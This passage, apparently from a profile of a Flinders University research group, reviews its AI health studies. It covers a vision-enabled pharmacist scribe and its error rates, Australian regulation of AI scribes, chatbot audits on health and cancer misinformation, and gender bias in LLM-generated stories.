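Newer models have since replaced those of November 2025. ChatGPT had moved to version 5.2 by January 2026, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested 11 chatbots, including all six platforms in Modi's study. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time. In August, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) was more encouraging, reporting that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but neither this test nor NewsGuard's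 focused on health.

The nearest later check on health claims tested three voice products. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked them to narrate false claims as if they were true. ChatGPT Voice and Amazon's Alexa+ declined all five health claims, and Google's Gemini Live repeated one. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live repeated foreign disinformation much more often, which fits the suspicion that developers guard health topics more closely than most. But five claims make a very small test. Even if they had been a random sample, declining all five would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

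## AI tools for pharmacists and cancer patients

Alongside the safety audits, Menz looks for ways to use AI in patient care. In a March 2026 interview in The Medical Republic, *What if your AI scribe could see as well as hear?*, he said his group takes "a balanced approach to AI". He expected clinicians to find many uses for it, mostly for the greater good, but warned about errors, bias and privacy.

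The group's AI scribe runs on Google's Gemini. The main concern is that an accidental error could end up in a patient's record. Deliberate misuse is less of a concern because a pharmacist taking notes does not want a false answer.

### What sound alone misses

A medication history is a list of the medicines a patient takes, which may differ from what doctors have prescribed. Hospital staff compile it on admission or soon after, and check it against the medication orders when the patient arrives, moves between services or goes home. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care recommends a structured interview and at least two sources of information, such as the patient and a community pharmacist.

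A patient may hold up a box and mention taking "one of these tablets at night", but an AI scribe that only processes sound misses the name and strength printed on the packet. Menz told newsGP, a news site for Australian general practitioners, that people will mention taking one Panadol in the morning and forget the strength (Attwooll, 2026, *Are ‘vision-enabled’ AI scribes on the horizon?*). That may not matter for an over-the-counter painkiller, but it matters a great deal for a high-risk medicine.

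### Building and testing the scribe

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues tested whether a camera could fill these gaps. Their study, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026 and is also the last chapter of Menz's PhD thesis.

Ten clinical pharmacists, working in five pairs, filmed 110 interviews. In each interview, one pharmacist wore Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which recorded video and sound, and the other played the patient. Each interview had a different scenario and usually involved three to five medicines. The scenarios reflected common illnesses in the United States.

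The team used ten of the recordings to develop the scribe. They kept rewriting the instructions for the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retraining it, until accuracy stopped improving at 208 of 210 entries. The final instructions split the task into steps and included examples of correct histories. In a second prompt, the team gave Gemini the video again, along with its draft, and told it to fix any errors or omissions. The scribe also produced screenshots of the labels and a full transcript so that a pharmacist could check its work.

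The team then stopped changing the system and tested it on the other 100 recordings. These gave 2,160 entries to check: three details about each patient and five about each of 372 medicines. Menz wrote the reference answers, the pharmacist Nicholas Scarfo reviewed them, and Hopkins settled disagreements. The same three people marked the scribe's output. Outside markers would have been better, but most entries, such as a date of birth, leave little room for judgment. The team also published the output so others could check it.

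Finally, the team ran the scribe on the same 100 recordings with the picture removed.

| Entry | Total | Correct with video | Correct with audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 300 | 288 (96%) | 272 (91%) |
| Medicine name | 372 | 363 (98%) | 297 (80%) |
| Strength and form | 372 | 362 (97%) | 105 (28%) |
| Dosing directions | 372 | 369 (99%) | 339 (91%) |
| Reason for use | 372 | 368 (99%) | 368 (99%) |
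| Clinical notes | 372 | 364 (98%) | 369 (99%) |
| All entries | 2,160 | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |

Strength and form, which are printed on the box, account for 257 of the 364 extra entries that the scribe got right with video. If strength and form were excluded, the scores would be 98% with video and 92% without it, a much smaller gap than the overall 17 percentage points. A camera would probably help less in a consultation that was mostly talk.

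### Omissions and commissions

With audio alone, the AI scribe made 358 omission errors, where available information was missing from its notes, and 52 commission errors, where it wrote incorrect information into them. With video, it made 10 omission errors and 36 commission errors.

The camera reduced omissions by 97%. Commission errors fell by less than a third, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.063). The study is strong evidence that video helps a scribe complete a medication history, but much weaker evidence that it prevents false entries.

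An accuracy of 98% can still mean many errors, because each history has many entries. There were 36 commission errors in 100 interviews, or more than one for every three patients on average.

Menz considers commission errors the most harmful. When this scribe omits something, it marks the entry as missing, so the pharmacist knows to ask the patient, but a commission error looks like any other entry. In one case, the scribe recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, which would not look odd to a busy reader. That difference of about 10% might do little harm, but the same kind of mistake could be serious with another drug.

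Other commission errors were more worrying. The scribe recorded a capsule combining dutasteride and tamsulosin, which treats an enlarged prostate, as one combining solifenacin and tamsulosin. Solifenacin treats an overactive bladder. The scribe also got nine dates of birth wrong and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

All these errors remained after Gemini checked its draft against the video. Menz told The Medical Republic that the team could not work out why they happened. He and his colleagues suggested several possible causes, including similar-looking products and mismatches between what people said and what was on camera at the time. Until someone finds the cause, it will be hard to predict which entries a pharmacist should distrust.

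### Limits of the simulation

The design favored the camera because every simulation included medicine packs, whereas real patients often leave their medicines at home. The actors did mention some products that were not in the room. The rooms were also quiet and well lit, and the labels were new. The interviews covered just under four medicines on average, and the team expected that longer lists might lower accuracy.

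The team also tuned the instructions for video and reused them for audio, so a scribe designed for audio might have scored above 81%. Better instructions could not recover a medicine's strength if nobody had said it aloud. But Sean Stevens, who chairs a digital health group at the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, told Attwooll that doctors who use audio scribes learn to put visual details into words. If a patient points to an elbow, the doctor says "your left elbow". A pharmacist could read labels aloud in the same way, so the 28% figure is probably too low for a pharmacist who is used to an audio scribe.

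Accuracy also varied between pharmacists, from 80% to 100% on patient details and from 86% to 100% on strength and form. Both differences were statistically significant, although the paper's conclusion describes the scribe's performance as consistent across all ten pharmacists. The team could not tell whether the differences came from how the pharmacists spoke and held up the packs, or from the scribe.

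No real patients took part. David Adam, a member of the college's expert committee on practice technology, told newsGP that the concept was at a very early stage. He thought the errors, including the scribe's mistake about a medicine's formulation, could be clinically significant. He also said smart glasses had run into problems in real-world trials, and he wanted to see this system in a real clinic.

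Menz described the study as a proof of concept and said that getting from there to routine use can take years. The team uploaded the recordings for processing afterwards, so the scribe did not yet work in real time. Hopkins expected more complete drafts to leave clinicians with less editing to do, which is plausible, but the study did not measure time.

### Privacy, checking and regulation

Menz expected privacy to be a major obstacle, because some people who accept a sound recording will not want to be filmed. His team warned that patients might withhold sensitive information, and suggested still pictures as an alternative to continuous video. Still pictures seem well suited to medication histories, where most of the benefit came from reading labels. Menz was confident in his own study's data handling, which he called "a closed loop", but said he would be very cautious about where some newer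 products send data.

He also insisted that a clinician check every document. "This is an augmented tool, not a replacement for clinical judgement," he said in Flinders University's *The next leap for AI scribes provides eyes in the clinic*. The screenshots and transcript are meant to help with this, and the team found them enough to correct all ten omissions. The study did not test whether busy pharmacists would use them to catch commission errors. The team worried about complacency, which may be worse with a scribe that is nearly always right.

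Doctors already use audio scribes widely. Attwooll reported that almost 40% of newsGP's readers had one by November 2025. Menz said in March 2026 that many scribes sat in a regulatory "grey area" and that it was hard to say where his own would fall.

Parts of that area have since become clearer. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records, transcribes or summarizes what people said. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a medical device, even if it carries a disclaimer, and its supplier must register it unless an exemption applies.

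In August 2026, the TGA announced that it would begin acting against suppliers that had not sought the necessary approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), the agency's Tracey Duffy said its review had also found poor monitoring of products already in use. The Flinders group called for this kind of surveillance of products in use in its AI vigilance proposal. Duffy said existing laws were adequate and the agency planned no new ones. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reported that eight of the 12 scribes the TGA evaluated had functions that made them medical devices, and that no supplier had registered its product as one.

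The regulatory status of the Flinders scribe is still uncertain. Under the TGA's guidance, putting information into a medication list for a clinician to review counts as administrative work. But the guidance is about conversations, and it excludes from regulation only scribes that add no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that copies "145 mg" from a box adds something nobody said. The team also suggested that later versions could record signs of pain or labored breathing, which would come closer to clinical assessment.

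### Chatbots as a source of cancer information

Patients can also consult a chatbot without a clinician to check the answer. In *Generative AI chatbots for reliable cancer information*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for people who ask in good faith. They put three simple questions about cancer to seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity) in eight languages (English, French, Chinese, Thai, Hindi, Nepali, Vietnamese and Arabic). The 336 answers work out to two per question for each chatbot in each language.

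None of the 42 English answers contained a clinically meaningful hallucination, a false statement by the model that could matter to a patient's care. Seven of the 294 answers in other languages (2.4%) did. The team saw this as a persistent gap between languages. There may be one, but the English sample is too small to show it. If English answers had the same 2.4% error rate, there would be about a 36% chance of finding no errors in 42 answers.

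References were a bigger weakness, as only 162 answers (48%) included valid ones. In the English answers, 39% of references were links to .com addresses, which the team treated as a sign of doubtful quality. This measure is rough, since The BMJ's website is also a .com address. Many answers were also hard to read, and the English ones were often above the reading level of an American eighth-grader (about age 13 or 14).

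The authors judged that chatbots had made substantial progress in two years. Researchers writing in *BMJ Open* were more pessimistic. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2025, and warned that using such chatbots without public education and oversight could amplify misinformation, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). They had deliberately chosen areas of health where misinformation was already common, whereas the Flinders questions were simple. Both conclusions could be right, because a chatbot can answer a basic question about cancer well but do badly on questions about a disputed diet or treatment.

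### Gender in stories about health workers

Menz has also studied bias in AI. For *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (2024), Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 for 100-word stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses, then counted the pronouns. They sent each model 500 requests per profession between December 2023 and January 2024.

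Nurses were women in 98% to 100% of the stories, compared with 88% in US census data. Depending on the model, women made up 50% to 84% of doctors, compared with 39% in the census, and 36% to 80% of surgeons, compared with 18%.

The team then added words describing personality or seniority and submitted another 43,200 requests. When they asked for an arrogant, impolite or unempathetic doctor or surgeon, fewer than 12% of the characters each model produced were women. Words such as "senior" and "chief" also reduced the share of women among doctors in three of the four models.

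The authors urged developers to make their models fair and inclusive but declined to say what the right proportions would be. Without a target, developers cannot know whether 84% is too many women or a welcome correction. The personality results are easier to judge, since asking for an arrogant doctor should not remove almost all the women from the stories.

### Designing AI with patients

In September 2026, Menz and 13 co-authors published a scoping review in the *European Journal of Cancer*, mapping the existing research on how people affected by cancer view generative AI. Flinders University reported that the team's search found 2,441 records, but only 32 studies had examined the views of patients, survivors or carers on the use of generative AI in their care.

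People generally liked AI when it made health information easier to find and read. Their trust often depended on whether the answers felt personal, emotionally appropriate and accurate. But most of the studies concerned cancer information or simplified clinical reports, so they provide little evidence of how patients would feel about other uses.

Only three of the 32 studies covered accountability. None covered patients' views on safety, transparency, equity or the preservation of human autonomy, so the research cannot show how much patients care about these things. The gap also affects the Flinders group's call for transparency under AI vigilance.

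Menz wanted patients, survivors and carers to have a meaningful role in how these tools are designed, governed and used. "Designing AI for patients is not the same as designing it with them," he said. The BMJ audit had included consumer advisers. Pharmacists played the patients in the scribe study, so it could not show whether real patients would let a pharmacist film them.
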